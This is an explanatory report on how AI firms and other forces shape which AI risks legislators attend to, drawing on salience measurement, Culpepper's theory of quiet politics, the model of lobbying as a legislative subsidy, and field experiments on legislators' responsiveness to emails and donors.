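# How AI Firms Shape Which Risks Legislators Treat as Salient

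## What it means for a risk to be salient to a legislator

Salience is how much attention and importance people give an issue. Political scientists apply the word to voters, the press and legislatures, and an issue can be salient to one while the others hardly notice it. AI became salient to the United States Congress soon after ChatGPT and similar tools arrived in late 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey, counted 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025.

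Members of Congress may worry about different dangers from AI, such as an engineered pandemic, teenagers who confide in chatbots, electricity bills near a new data centre, or China. Legislators cannot act on everything. In 2025 state lawmakers introduced 1,208 bills related to AI and enacted 144, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. The companies that build AI have a stake in which dangers legislators address, because each danger would require a different law, and they have lobbyists, expert staff and money to press their view. Some observers hold that the companies largely set the terms on which legislators think about AI. Others answer that the companies disagree among themselves, often lose, and must compete with voters, news events and party leaders for a legislator's attention.

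### Measuring salience

Researchers usually measure public salience with a survey question. Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and respondents answer in their own words. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tables show that in one 2026 poll, 26% named the government and 17% the cost of living. Only 1% gave an answer that Gallup files under the advancement of computers and technology, and there is no separate category for AI. That 1% may understate concern about AI, because a respondent who expects AI to take their job could be counted under jobs (also 1%), and one who blames a data centre for a power bill could be counted under the cost of living.

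The survey question about the "most important problem" also combines two things that Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, separated: the importance of an issue and the degree to which it is a problem. Importance is the weight *b* that a person gives the issue when judging politicians. The degree of the problem is the distance |*S* − *Q*| between what the person wants (*S*) and what policy or conditions provide (*Q*). An "important problem" is the product of the two, and the question identifies only the issue with the largest product. Suppose that for one voter, AI has a weight of 0.2 and a distance of 5, for a product of 1.0, while the cost of living has a weight of 0.3 and a distance of 4, for a product of 1.2. The voter answers "the cost of living". If prices settle and that distance falls to 3, the product drops to 0.9 and the answer becomes AI, although its weight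 and distance are the same as before.

In American data for 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found, as expected, that people named the economy more often when economic indicators worsened, and foreign affairs more often when dislike of Russia grew. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" produced very similar answers. But Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, found more concern about global warming with a new version of the question than with the standard one.

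Researchers measure media salience by counting stories, or stories in prominent places. In *Measuring Issue Salience*, Epstein and Segal (2000) proposed press coverage as a sign of what political elites consider salient, and tried it on Supreme Court cases by checking the front page of the *New York Times*. The proxy is convenient but needs care here, because a company's publicity can increase press coverage without changing what legislators consider salient.

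Legislative salience leaves the fullest record. *Congressional Hearings Data Codebook* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset of all congressional hearings since 1946, and the Congressional Bills Project holds more than 400,000 bills. Other researchers count speeches or social media posts. A member can easily introduce a bill or give a speech, partly to be seen as caring, whereas a hearing uses committee time that the chair controls.

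Even careful counts of AI laws differ. For 2025, Stanford HAI reports 150 state AI laws and MultiState reports 144, and Stanford's researchers included only laws whose text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". Small differences between years or trackers therefore mean little, but large differences between subjects are more informative. From 2017 to 2025, House hearings on AI included 49 witnesses on national security and defence, 20 on user risks, rights and protections, 15 on education and the workforce, and 3 on energy.

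### Frames and agendas

A frame is a way of describing an issue that emphasizes some features and so suggests certain causes and remedies. An example of an issue that can be framed is a teenager coming to harm after months of conversation with a companion chatbot, a program that acts as a friend or partner.

If legislators see companion chatbots as a child-safety problem, the cause of harm is a minor's access to an unsuitable product, and the remedies are age checks, parental controls and warnings. State legislators have mostly taken this approach. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 14 new laws on companion chatbots by July, most of which build on earlier laws in California and New York that require warnings and measures against self-harm and sexual content involving minors. If legislators see a product-liability problem, the cause is a defective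 design, and the remedy is a lawsuit for damages, which an injured adult could also bring. If they see a free-speech problem, the conversation is expression, the danger is that officials will decide what a program may say, and the remedy is government restraint. A chatbot company might well prefer age checks to open-ended liability, since age checks leave its adult business mostly intact. It could therefore gain a good deal from a change of frame even if chatbots remained just as salient to legislators.

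Agenda-setting is influence over which problems legislators consider, rather than how they decide them. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, distinguishes the public agenda (what citizens discuss) from the institutional agenda of Congress, and describes three frames that competed to shape AI's place on both. An innovation frame stresses growth and tends to go with research money and training. An ethics frame stresses bias, rights and safety, and tends to go with stricter rules. A competition frame stresses the threat of losing to China. Schiff adds that a frame can change who counts as having a stake or relevant expertise. For example, parents have a much stronger claim to testify when the subject is child safety than when it is military advantage.

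### The risks and the firms

Researchers have drawn up several lists of AI risks. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) summarises one with six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious use, harms from human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harm. A later list adds a seventh area for dangers such as loss of control over very capable systems. Neither has an area for the fear of falling behind China, which a list for legislators has to include because it is among the most prominent concerns in Congress.

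Each risk suggests remedies, and the remedies would apply to different companies. The last two columns below are inferred from what each remedy would require, so a firm's public position may differ.

| Risk | Remedies it suggests | Firms the remedies would cost | Firms they would help or spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, such as loss of control or a biological or cyber attack | Safety plans, incident reports, outside audits, licences | Frontier developers; open-weight developers, if they must control a model after release | Large developers that already do this work; firms that only use AI |
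| Harm to children and to users' mental health | Age checks, warnings, self-harm protocols, liability | Operators of companion and general chatbots | Chipmakers; developers that sell mainly to businesses |
| Discrimination in hiring, housing or medical care | Impact assessments, audits, rights of appeal | Employers, insurers, hospitals and their software suppliers | Frontier developers, if the duties fall on the user of the system |
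| Job loss | Retraining, income support, taxes on automation | Developers and users of AI, if a tax pays for it | The same firms, if the public pays |
| Deepfakes and false information | Labels, provenance data, duties to remove content | Makers of image and video generators; online platforms | Chipmakers; sellers of business software |
| Power bills and water use | Separate electricity tariffs, disclosure, moratoria, an end to tax breaks | Data-centre builders; chipmakers, through lost sales | Firms whose data centres already run |
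| Losing a race with China | Research money, quick permits, light or uniform rules, export controls | Chipmakers, under export controls | Developers and investors, under light rules; frontier developers, if controls slow Chinese rivals |

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A safety rule costs them money, but it may cost a smaller rival proportionately more. According to Brennen, laws that California and New York passed in 2025 require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents. A company that already employs people for this work can comply more easily than one that would have to hire them.

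Open-weight developers publish the numerical parameters of their models so that anyone can run them. They cannot recall a model once others have copied it, so a duty to monitor or withdraw models after release could end that business model. Chipmakers sell to almost everyone in the industry. Age checks on chatbots cost them nearly nothing, while export controls block sales to some customers and a moratorium on data centres reduces demand. Investors with stakes in many start-ups have reason to dislike any fixed cost of compliance. Firms that deploy AI, such as hospitals, insurers and retailers, bear most of the cost of discrimination rules and could gain from laws that shift liability to the developer.

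All of these groups lobby. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found that the clients with the most AI lobbyists in 2025 included the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the American Hospital Association, the electric utilities' trade association and Walmart. A company can also belong to more than one group. Google, for example, trains frontier models, publishes open-weight ones, designs chips and uses AI throughout its services.

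Firms' interests converge on some subjects. Tanglis and O'Grady describe a trade group formed in November 2025, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include Meta, Microsoft, Google, ExxonMobil and Andreessen Horowitz. The coalition promises to "fortify our nation's security in the AI race against China". It focuses on data centres, which many local residents associate with electricity bills, and it asks legislators to see them as a matter of national security. The coalition is openly framing the issue, though its slogan alone is not evidence that any legislator changed their mind.

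### Three levels of power

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about where to look for power, and Lukes (2012) summarizes the main positions. The most visible form of power is winning an open conflict. Robert Dahl looked for this kind of power in decisions made in the city of New Haven and concluded that no single elite ruled, because different groups prevailed on different issues. An AI company would exercise this kind of power if it persuaded a committee to strike an audit requirement from a bill.

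Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that Dahl's method misses conflicts that never reach a vote. Their paper *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) defines "nondecision-making" as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. A hearing on job loss that no chair schedules could be an example, if somebody worked to keep it off the calendar.

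Suppression is hard to tell from ordinary neglect. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documents of seven families of AI models from 2022 to 2025 and found plenty on discrimination, harmful content, misuse and factual errors, but little on addiction to chatbots or on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. They offer five explanations, a list they say rests heavily on their own perception. Two of these, corporate incentives and the industry's hold on academic research, are consistent with industry power causing the gap. The other three are that developers put legal duties first, that these harms are hard to identify, and that researchers favour tractable problems. These three could apply even if nobody suppressed the subject.

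Lukes added a level at which the powerful shape what other people want, so that no grievance forms and there is nothing to suppress. For example, a legislator might sincerely come to believe that AI policy is about the race with China because the people who seemed to understand the technology talked about little else. Lukes concedes that when nobody objects, it is hard for an observer to tell whether power produced the consent or people simply agree.

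### The test of influence

Much writing on business and government treats influence as a form of regulatory capture. Engstrom (2013) gives the standard definition of capture as a process that directs policy away from the public interest and towards the interests of a regulated industry. Engstrom warns that applying this definition requires some conception of the public interest and a difficult judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, add that the shift must be consistent or repeated and must result from the industry's own "intent and action". Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one could infer the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed, but this is of limited use for AI because Congress has passed no comprehensive statute on it.

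Influence over salience is easier to define because it requires no judgment about the public interest. A company that persuades senators to take biological misuse seriously has influenced salience even if the senators and the public are better off for it. The definition still requires the comparison that Engstrom calls difficult, because a firm has influenced which risks are salient only if legislators would otherwise have attended to different ones.

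Agreement between a firm and a legislator does not meet this test. Imagine that an executive tells a committee that America must outrun China, and a senator repeats the line a week later. The executive may have persuaded the senator, but the senator may have said the same for ten years, or both may have reacted to news of a strong Chinese model. The executive may also have picked the message because it would please this senator, a possibility Bachrach and Baratz discuss under the name "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only the bills that most members already like will see them all pass, but this does not show that the president has power over Congress.

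None of the usual research methods fully closes the gap. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, sorts them into three approaches and finds shortcomings in each. Process-tracing follows a decision step by step through documents and interviews, and can miss whatever participants did not record or will not admit. Studies of attributed influence rely on insiders' accounts of who mattered, so they measure reputation. Studies of preference attainment compare what a group wanted with what it got, and cannot by themselves separate influence from luck. Statistical work on attention has a similar limit. Schiff cautions that when the public and Congress turn to the same issue, this is better understood as congruence than as strict causation.

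A lack of change is just as hard to interpret. If public worry about jobs would have led to a dozen hearings but lobbying kept the number to two, a researcher would see only the two hearings. Legislators may also avoid a topic because they expect companies to object, and then there may be no lobbying to find.

The state AI laws of 2026 show why it is hard to judge influence without knowing what legislators would have done otherwise, though this case involves a president rather than a firm. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome, and it exempted child safety and data centres. State legislators then passed many laws on those two subjects. Brennen thinks the order may have affected what states took up, but that both subjects would probably have drawn significant attention without it.

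## Theory: business influence when the public is and is not watching

Nobody can observe what legislators would have done without the AI companies. But researchers can test a theory of when business influence should be strong or weak by comparing issues of each kind, or by following one issue from before the public noticed it. In a well-known theory of this sort, Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, argues that business usually gets its way on issues that voters ignore and often loses on issues that they follow.

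### Quiet politics

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. The opening chapter, *Corporate Control and Political Salience*, explains that the rules matter to many people besides investors because wages, pensions and health care often depend on bargains struck inside a company, which a new owner may undo. Yet voters rarely pay attention to the subject. In all four countries, the managers of large firms got the rules they favoured, often against substantial political opposition. The rules differ between countries largely because the managers wanted different things.

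Culpepper argues that a party gains almost no votes by challenging managers over takeovers if voters do not care about the issue. The party would also have to master a technical subject and then fight people who know it better. In the chapter *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*, Culpepper therefore expects parties of both the left and the right to defer to managers, and notes that social democrats in the Netherlands, Sweden, France and Germany have readily switched sides on such questions.

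Few politicians have studied the subject, so they depend on managers to explain it and tend to accept the managers' account of what is workable. Reporters are in much the same position. Managers can give them an explanation and a good quote, so the managers' way of describing the problem reaches the newspapers too.

Governments also let informal committees that include managers write rules. *Quiet politics*, an online review of the book, describes the Peters Committee, which drew up a voluntary code for Dutch companies in 1997. A former chief executive chaired it, and the association of listed companies, the pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange had seats, but the unions did not. Companies essentially ignored its forty recommendations. Scholars of finance cite the committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper considers it a success for the managers who dominated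 it, because their takeover defences survived.

Culpepper calls this pattern quiet politics and traces managers' influence to lobbying capacity and deference, not campaign donations. The book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." In noisy politics, where large numbers of voters take a sustained interest, the managers' advantages lose much of their force. Reporters then have a reason to learn the details, ambitious politicians have a reason to oppose the managers, and the public may demand something the managers dislike.

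Salience here means salience to the public, so a risk can be salient to a congressional committee and still belong to quiet politics. Culpepper's theory would predict the most deference to companies when a committee studies a danger few voters have heard of.

### Takeovers and executive pay

Executive pay is a useful comparison with takeovers because managers care about both and bring the same lobbyists and claim to expertise to each, but voters have strong views about pay. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, summarise a Swiss case that André Mach and colleagues studied. After Swissair collapsed in 2001, the public learned how much managers had earned even where they had plainly failed. Campaigners launched an initiative against "fat-cat salaries" in 2006 and gathered the 100,000 signatures they needed. It passed in March 2013 with 67.9% of the vote, despite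 opposition from business. In the United States, *Say on Pay in the Dodd-Frank Act* recounts that an outcry over pay after the 2008 crisis came before the law that gave shareholders an advisory vote on it.

The comparison is suggestive, but the two issues differ in more than public attention. Anyone can understand a large bonus for a failed executive, and most people find it unfair, whereas few can say what a takeover defence is. Business may lose because an issue is simple and offends people, while the public attention that such issues attract has little effect on the outcome. AI risks differ in the same two ways. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm resembles executive pay, while a rule about how developers should test a model for knowledge of biological weapons is much closer to takeover law.

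### Instrumental and structural power

Firms gain instrumental power through deliberate acts such as lobbying, contacting the press and taking seats on committees. They have structural power because governments depend on their ordinary business decisions. Jobs and tax revenue depend on where companies invest, so a minister may drop a proposal that investors would dislike even before anyone lobbies against it.

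Firms often combine the two by warning in public about what a law would do to investment. Swiss businesses did this to oppose a proposed increase in inheritance tax, and voters soundly rejected the increase. British companies gave similar warnings about leaving the European Union before the 2016 referendum, but their opponents called the warnings "Project Fear" and voters chose to leave. Morgan and Ibsen attribute the difference largely to unity. Swiss firms shared a commitment to international expansion and could argue for the same position, while some British manufacturers, hedge funds and small firms wanted to leave and others kept silent for fear of offending customers.

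Structural power also varies between firms in the same country. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) cites research by Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan on Hungary, whose growth depended on German carmakers. Viktor Orbán's government kept its bargains with the carmakers while imposing punishing taxes on foreign banks. Governments and firms can also depend on each other. Irish governments needed investment from Silicon Valley firms, which needed Ireland's low taxes and its government's support in negotiations with the rest of the European Union.

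A government that expects a handful of AI developers to deliver its economic growth or military lead may hesitate to regulate them even if they never ask for anything. Lobbyists who talk about the race with China also remind legislators of that dependence.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) collects several facts that fit poorly with the common views that lobbying buys votes or changes minds. Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. The typical campaign contribution from a political action committee was under $1,000, which is very little to pay for a legislator's vote or time. One careful study of American farm bills estimated that farm groups won votes by raising their contributions by only $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990. Legislators also readily meet public-interest groups that have neither money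 nor large memberships to offer.

Hall and Deardorff proposed that lobbyists mostly help legislators do their work. They assume that legislators must work to influence policy, have limited time and staff, and care about several issues to different degrees, and that lobbyists are more specialised than legislators. A lobbyist supplies policy analysis, information about how members will vote, and labour such as drafting amendments. In economists' terms, this help changes legislators' budget of time and staff but not their preferences.

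An invented example shows how this could change which AI risks get attention. Suppose an office has 30 staff hours a week for AI, and the legislator cares equally about two risks, job loss and the misuse of AI to make weapons. Let *m* be the hours of competent work done on misuse and *j* the hours done on job loss. Let the legislator's satisfaction be √*m* + √*j*, so that each extra hour on a risk adds less than the one before. Without help, the office does best by spending 15 hours on each.

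Now suppose an AI company that also worries about misuse gives the office 10 hours' worth of finished work on it, such as a briefing and a speech. The office then has 40 hours of work to divide and still wants an even split. Staff therefore cut their own time on misuse to 10 hours and spend 20 on job loss, so half of the company's gift in effect supports work on job loss.

The company can prevent this by offering its experts for joint work, with one expert hour for every hour that staff spend on misuse. Hall and Deardorff call this a matching grant and think it is the more realistic model, since a lobbyist's amendment makes no progress unless the legislator's own staff take it up. An hour of staff time on misuse now produces two hours of work. The office does best by moving 20 of its own hours to misuse, which leaves 10 for jobs.

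| Invented case | Staff hours on misuse | Company hours on misuse | Total work on misuse | Staff hours on job loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No help | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Ten hours of finished work | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Matching help | 20 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Matching help, but the legislator always divides staff time equally | 15 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Matching help, but the legislator insists on equal progress | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

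The legislator in the third row still believes that job loss matters as much as misuse, but the office now does four times as much work on misuse as on jobs. The last two rows show that whether work on one risk crowds out work on the other depends on how willing the legislator is to trade progress on one for progress on the other. Hall and Deardorff likewise conclude that effort on other issues may rise or fall.

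Their model has several testable implications. Lobbyists should concentrate on their strongest allies, ignore opponents and seldom approach the undecided. They should favour productive allies, such as committee leaders, who have more professional staff and more control over the agenda. For AI, these would include the committee chairs who decide which hearings take place. Public-interest groups should also gain access, because they too can supply research. A well-staffed charity working on catastrophic risk or discrimination could subsidise legislators' attention to its subject.

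This account gives framing a smaller role than many observers of AI policy do. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists try to frame issues, but object that nobody had explained why a rival could not counter a lobbyist's frame. In AI policy, one reason may be that the rival lacks the staff. The account also assumes that legislators can see what a lobbyist wants. They usually can, since companies testify and publish their positions, but knowing a company's aims does little to help them judge its technical claims about what an AI model can do.

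### Objections and amendments

Culpepper's book treats public attention mainly as a condition that companies face. Morgan and Ibsen object that people and organisations make issues salient or keep them obscure. In March 2014 only 13% of British adults named Europe among their top three concerns for the next election, but within a few years it had become the defining issue of British politics. Companies usually try to keep issues quiet, but they sometimes publicise them. Eileen Keller, whose research Morgan and Ibsen cite, found that German banks campaigned publicly against European capital requirements, the rules on how much of their own money banks must use to fund their lending. The banks persuaded other businesses and unions that the rules would reduce credit for small and medium-sized firms, and the European Union loosened the requirements.

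The theory is hard to apply to AI if companies help determine how much attention a risk receives, because a researcher then cannot take that attention as given when measuring companies' influence. Culpepper accepts only part of this criticism. He replies that some subjects, such as income tax, immigration and executive pay, are typically salient wherever they arise. Job loss and harm to children probably belong in this group. The loss of human control over an AI system was not an established public concern when it reached legislators, so companies and campaigners had more room to influence how salient it became.

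Populism is another complication. Michael Gove, a Conservative minister, said during the referendum campaign that people "have had enough of experts", and politicians who share this view will give less weight to a company's expertise. Culpepper thinks this weakens business on the subjects populists care about. But when populists draw attention to one subject, business can keep its influence over others. Orbán's loud nationalism centred on culture and immigration, and the bargains with carmakers continued in private.

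Business has also become more divided, and single firms such as Google and Amazon now matter more than the associations that used to speak for whole industries. According to research by Scott James that Culpepper cites, when the British government decided to impose structural reforms on large banks after the financial crisis, each bank fought over its own problem and they stopped acting together. Firms left out of private bargains may also try to draw public attention to an issue. Developers of open-weight models, for instance, would have reason to publicise a safety rule that their larger rivals had negotiated in private.

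Mark Smith argued in *American Business and Political Power* (2000) that business tends to have less influence when companies agree. Companies tend to unite on broad questions such as taxes, pollution and product liability, which also attract press coverage and divide the parties. Legislators then pay attention to voters, so a united business community wins mainly when the public already supports it. The Swiss inheritance tax fits Smith's account fairly well, since business won that fight by swinging public opinion. The American drug industry is harder to fit into any account in which public attention defeats business, because it held off Medicare price negotiation for nearly two decades while high drug prices were a familiar public complaint.

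The loyalty of their users may also protect large technology companies. Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen made this argument in a 2020 article about platforms such as Amazon. When a legislator threatens a service that people use every day, those people may side with the company. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) cites that article for the point that business sometimes blocks or dilutes rules with consumers' "tacit support". Many people now use chatbots daily, so AI companies may have some of the same protection, at least until users believe that a company has wronged them.

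### An experiment on scandal

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden event that draws public attention to a problem. Older research mostly looked at disasters such as oil spills. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler argue that corporate scandals can also be focusing events, and that they divide voters by party less than political scandals do because politicians on all sides can denounce the company. They tested the effect on voters with a survey experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

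In March 2023 respondents answered questions about their politics and technology regulation. Ten days later the researchers invited them to a second survey and randomly assigned them to read one of two articles. One described the 2018 scandal in which Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained private information on up to 87 million Facebook users through an app. The other described the ordinary business of a large retailer, such as Office Depot in the United States. Both surveys were completed by 3,986 people.

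Respondents then rated four statements about regulating technology companies, how important the subject was to them personally, and how likely they were to take political action on it, all on five-point scales. In every country, those who had read about the scandal were more favourable to regulation. The difference was 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in the United Kingdom. The researchers had expected no effect on views of regulation in the United States, where the largest technology companies are based. The effect did not differ significantly between left-wing and right-wing respondents.

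Personal importance rose by 0.44 points on average across the four countries, and by as much as 0.55 in France and the United States. Effects on intended political action were weaker and not statistically significant in France or the United Kingdom. Among people who read the scandal article, strong support for regulation rose between the first and second surveys from 36% to 50% of centrists and conservatives, and from 53% to 63% of progressives. These increases compare the same people before and after, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the comparison with the retail article.

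Anger rose by 1.58 points, far more than anything else the researchers measured. People who had been less angry at technology companies beforehand also moved further towards regulation (0.32 points, against 0.13 for the angrier group), so the article did not only affect people who were already hostile. The researchers report that anger accounts for more than 99% of the scandal's effects. That figure deserves some caution because they randomised the article but not the anger, and a person whom the story made angry may also have come to care about regulation for some other reason. Multiplying their coefficients attributes only about 0.31 points of the 0.44-point rise in importance to anger.

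Because the comparison article was about a retailer, it is unclear how much of the rise in importance came from the scandal and how much from simply reading about a technology company. A neutral article about Facebook would have helped separate the two. The researchers point out that readers of the scandal article also learned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which could have provoked them independently. Respondents answered soon after reading, so the experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts. They also rated technology regulation by itself, without having to rank it against the cost of living or any other concern.

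Most importantly for this report, the respondents were ordinary citizens, not legislators. Before a scandal changes a committee's agenda, newspapers must keep covering it, enough voters must stay interested, and legislators must believe that those voters will act. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler find that the people who came to see the subject as more important had previously been unlikely to take part in politics around it. Legislators might worry about mobilizing such voters, but the experiment did not measure whether any do.

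### Predictions for AI

Culpepper has begun to apply these ideas to AI. In *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), an interview on the Democracy Paradox podcast, he says that the public wants guardrails while elites want to "let it rip", and that AI companies have so far persuaded politicians to avoid rules that would slow them. He thinks this may not last, and that events such as job losses, a financial crash or an AI-assisted attack on hospitals could turn opinion against the industry. Such an event would not by itself determine what a new law contains. In the reforms that Culpepper and Lee have studied, public anger created an opening, and somebody who had been promoting a solution for years then used it, as AI companies with draft legislation ready could also do.

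The theories disagree about several things that researchers can observe.

| Question | One prediction | A rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| On which AI risks do companies have most influence? | Technical ones that few voters follow, such as dangerous-capability testing (quiet politics) | Any risk whose remedy seems to threaten investment or the lead over China, however closely voters follow it (structural power) |
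| What happens as public attention grows? | Legislators turn to risks that companies would rather avoid, and companies lose more often (quiet politics) | Companies campaign in public, change the frame and often still win (Morgan and Ibsen) |
| Whom do company lobbyists help? | Strong allies and committee leaders, who then do more work without changing their views (legislative subsidy) | Undecided legislators, whose views then change (persuasion) |
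| What happens to risks that no well-funded group promotes? | Legislators give them less time, because subsidised work draws staff away (subsidy with crowding out) | They keep their place or gain, because help with one subject frees time for others (subsidy without crowding out) |
| What happens when AI companies unite? | They meet strong opposition, because the issues that unite them also interest voters (Smith) | They can win even in public, as Swiss business did on inheritance tax (Morgan and Ibsen) |

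A single success or defeat will not show which of these theories is right. If a company wins on a technical rule, quiet politics and structural power both explain it. Cases where the theories predict different outcomes are more informative, such as a rule that the public strongly supports but that companies say would drive investment abroad. The growth of public attention to AI in 2026 also allows a comparison over time, though companies were among those competing for that attention.

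Frontier developers pose an awkward problem for the theory of quiet politics because they publicize the dangers of their own product. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The German banks also spoke out publicly, but they warned about the harm regulation would do. If business has more influence when the public is not watching, companies that warn the public their technology might kill everyone appear to be making a serious mistake.

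Executives who warn of catastrophe may simply believe their warnings. If so, their companies should support binding rules that cost them money, and should say the same things to legislators in private as in public. The executives may instead prefer attention to catastrophe over present harms, such as lost jobs, because the remedies for catastrophe are further off or easier for them to accept. Their warnings should then increase when other harms threaten to dominate the agenda, and legislators who hear the warnings should spend less time on those harms. A company might also want safety rules that burden smaller rivals more. It would then favour fixed duties, such as safety plans and audits, and resist penalties that grow with a company's size.

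The explanation closest to Culpepper's own theory is that companies can publicize a danger while saying little in public about the remedy. A warning makes the subject seem urgent and difficult, which gives legislators more reason to consult people who understand the technology, most of whom work for the companies. In the interview, Culpepper makes a similar point about Anthropic, which asks for regulation, when he says that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, "wants it on his terms". If this is right, developers' public warnings should coincide with detailed private work on definitions, thresholds and enforcement, and developers should have the most influence over those details.

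These motives can coexist. An executive may sincerely fear catastrophe and also prefer a law the company can easily obey. Sincere warnings could change the agenda as much as calculated ones.

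## Experiments: what moves attention, and whether extinction warnings crowd out other harms

Researchers can test what gets legislators' attention by randomly assigning different messages to their offices and comparing the responses. Because the groups of offices are otherwise alike, a clear difference in responses probably comes from the message. Political scientists have done this with emails about AI and, on other subjects, with meeting requests and imaginary letters from constituents.

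### Emails to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested what makes state legislators take an interest in AI. In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT, they worked with a leading AI think tank to email nearly every state legislative office in the United States, more than 7,300 in all. The six versions of the email combined three kinds of content with two frames.

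Some emails told a story, for example about growing competition between the United States and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others offered expert information and fact sheets. Each of these emails stressed either economic and technological competition or the ethical and social effects of AI. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers recorded whether an office clicked a link to read more, registered for the webinar or attended it.

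Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email and stories raised it by 34%, and Schiff and Schiff consider the two equally effective. These are relative gains, which can make a small effect sound large. If 5 in every 100 control offices had engaged, a 34% gain would add only 1.7 offices per hundred, whereas if 20 had engaged, it would add 6.8.

The two frames drew equal engagement in both parties. This surprised Schiff and Schiff, since policymakers often discuss AI as a tool of innovation. But if each frame went to half the offices and 5% of them engaged, chance could hide a gap of about one percentage point, a fifth of the engagement rate. So it is unlikely that either frame was far better at getting attention, though one may have had a modest edge.

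A company or campaigner could therefore not have gained much attention in 2021 just by choosing the right frame. The frame may still have affected how legislators responded. A legislator who read about Robert Williams might think of rules for police software, while one who read about China might think of research funding. If offices will read about either, their attention depends a lot on who writes to them most often and with the best material, which favours companies with large policy staffs.

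The think tank had no product to sell, so legislators might respond differently to a company. They might distrust its email, or answer more readily because a famous firm could bring jobs to the state. Clicking a link also takes only seconds, so it doesn't show that a legislator would hold a hearing. Attention doesn't guarantee support either. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies.

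Offices in states that had not yet passed an AI law were more likely to engage, which suggests that the same emails would be less effective today. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reports that by March 2026, Democratic state lawmakers around the country were sharing bill language and information about industry lobbying in a private group chat. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary of research at New York University, reports that state legislators also respond to national politicians and local constituents, especially politically engaged partisans in their own states.

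Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more than the others. This fits Hall and Deardorff's expectation that lobbyists will favour productive offices. It also means the legislatures with the least expertise of their own were the hardest to reach.

### Who gets a meeting

A meeting with a member of Congress takes up far more of an office's time than an email. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016) tested whether political donors can get meetings more easily. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked 191 U.S. representatives to each meet with about a dozen of its local members. The representatives all belonged to the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill.

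Everyone CREDO recruited for the meetings had donated to political campaigns, but CREDO told only a third of the offices this, chosen at random. Its emails asked those offices to meet "local campaign donors", while otherwise identical emails asked the rest to meet "local constituents".

| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---:|---:|
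| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

About half the offices agreed to some kind of meeting whichever email they received, but donors were much more likely to get a senior person. They met a chief of staff or someone more senior in 8 of 64 offices, compared with 3 of 127 in the other group. That difference is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.006), though it rests on few meetings. The difference for members of Congress alone is less certain (*p* = 0.07).

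A chief of staff can bring a subject to the member's attention. Most of the "constituents" who got a meeting saw a legislative assistant or district director, who works on policy but is less senior, and others saw a district aide who rarely deals with policy. Kalla and Broockman also point out that time spent with donors leaves less time for others. The emails did not say the donors had given to that member, so offices may have responded in the hope of a future donation. They may also have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared strongly about the bill.

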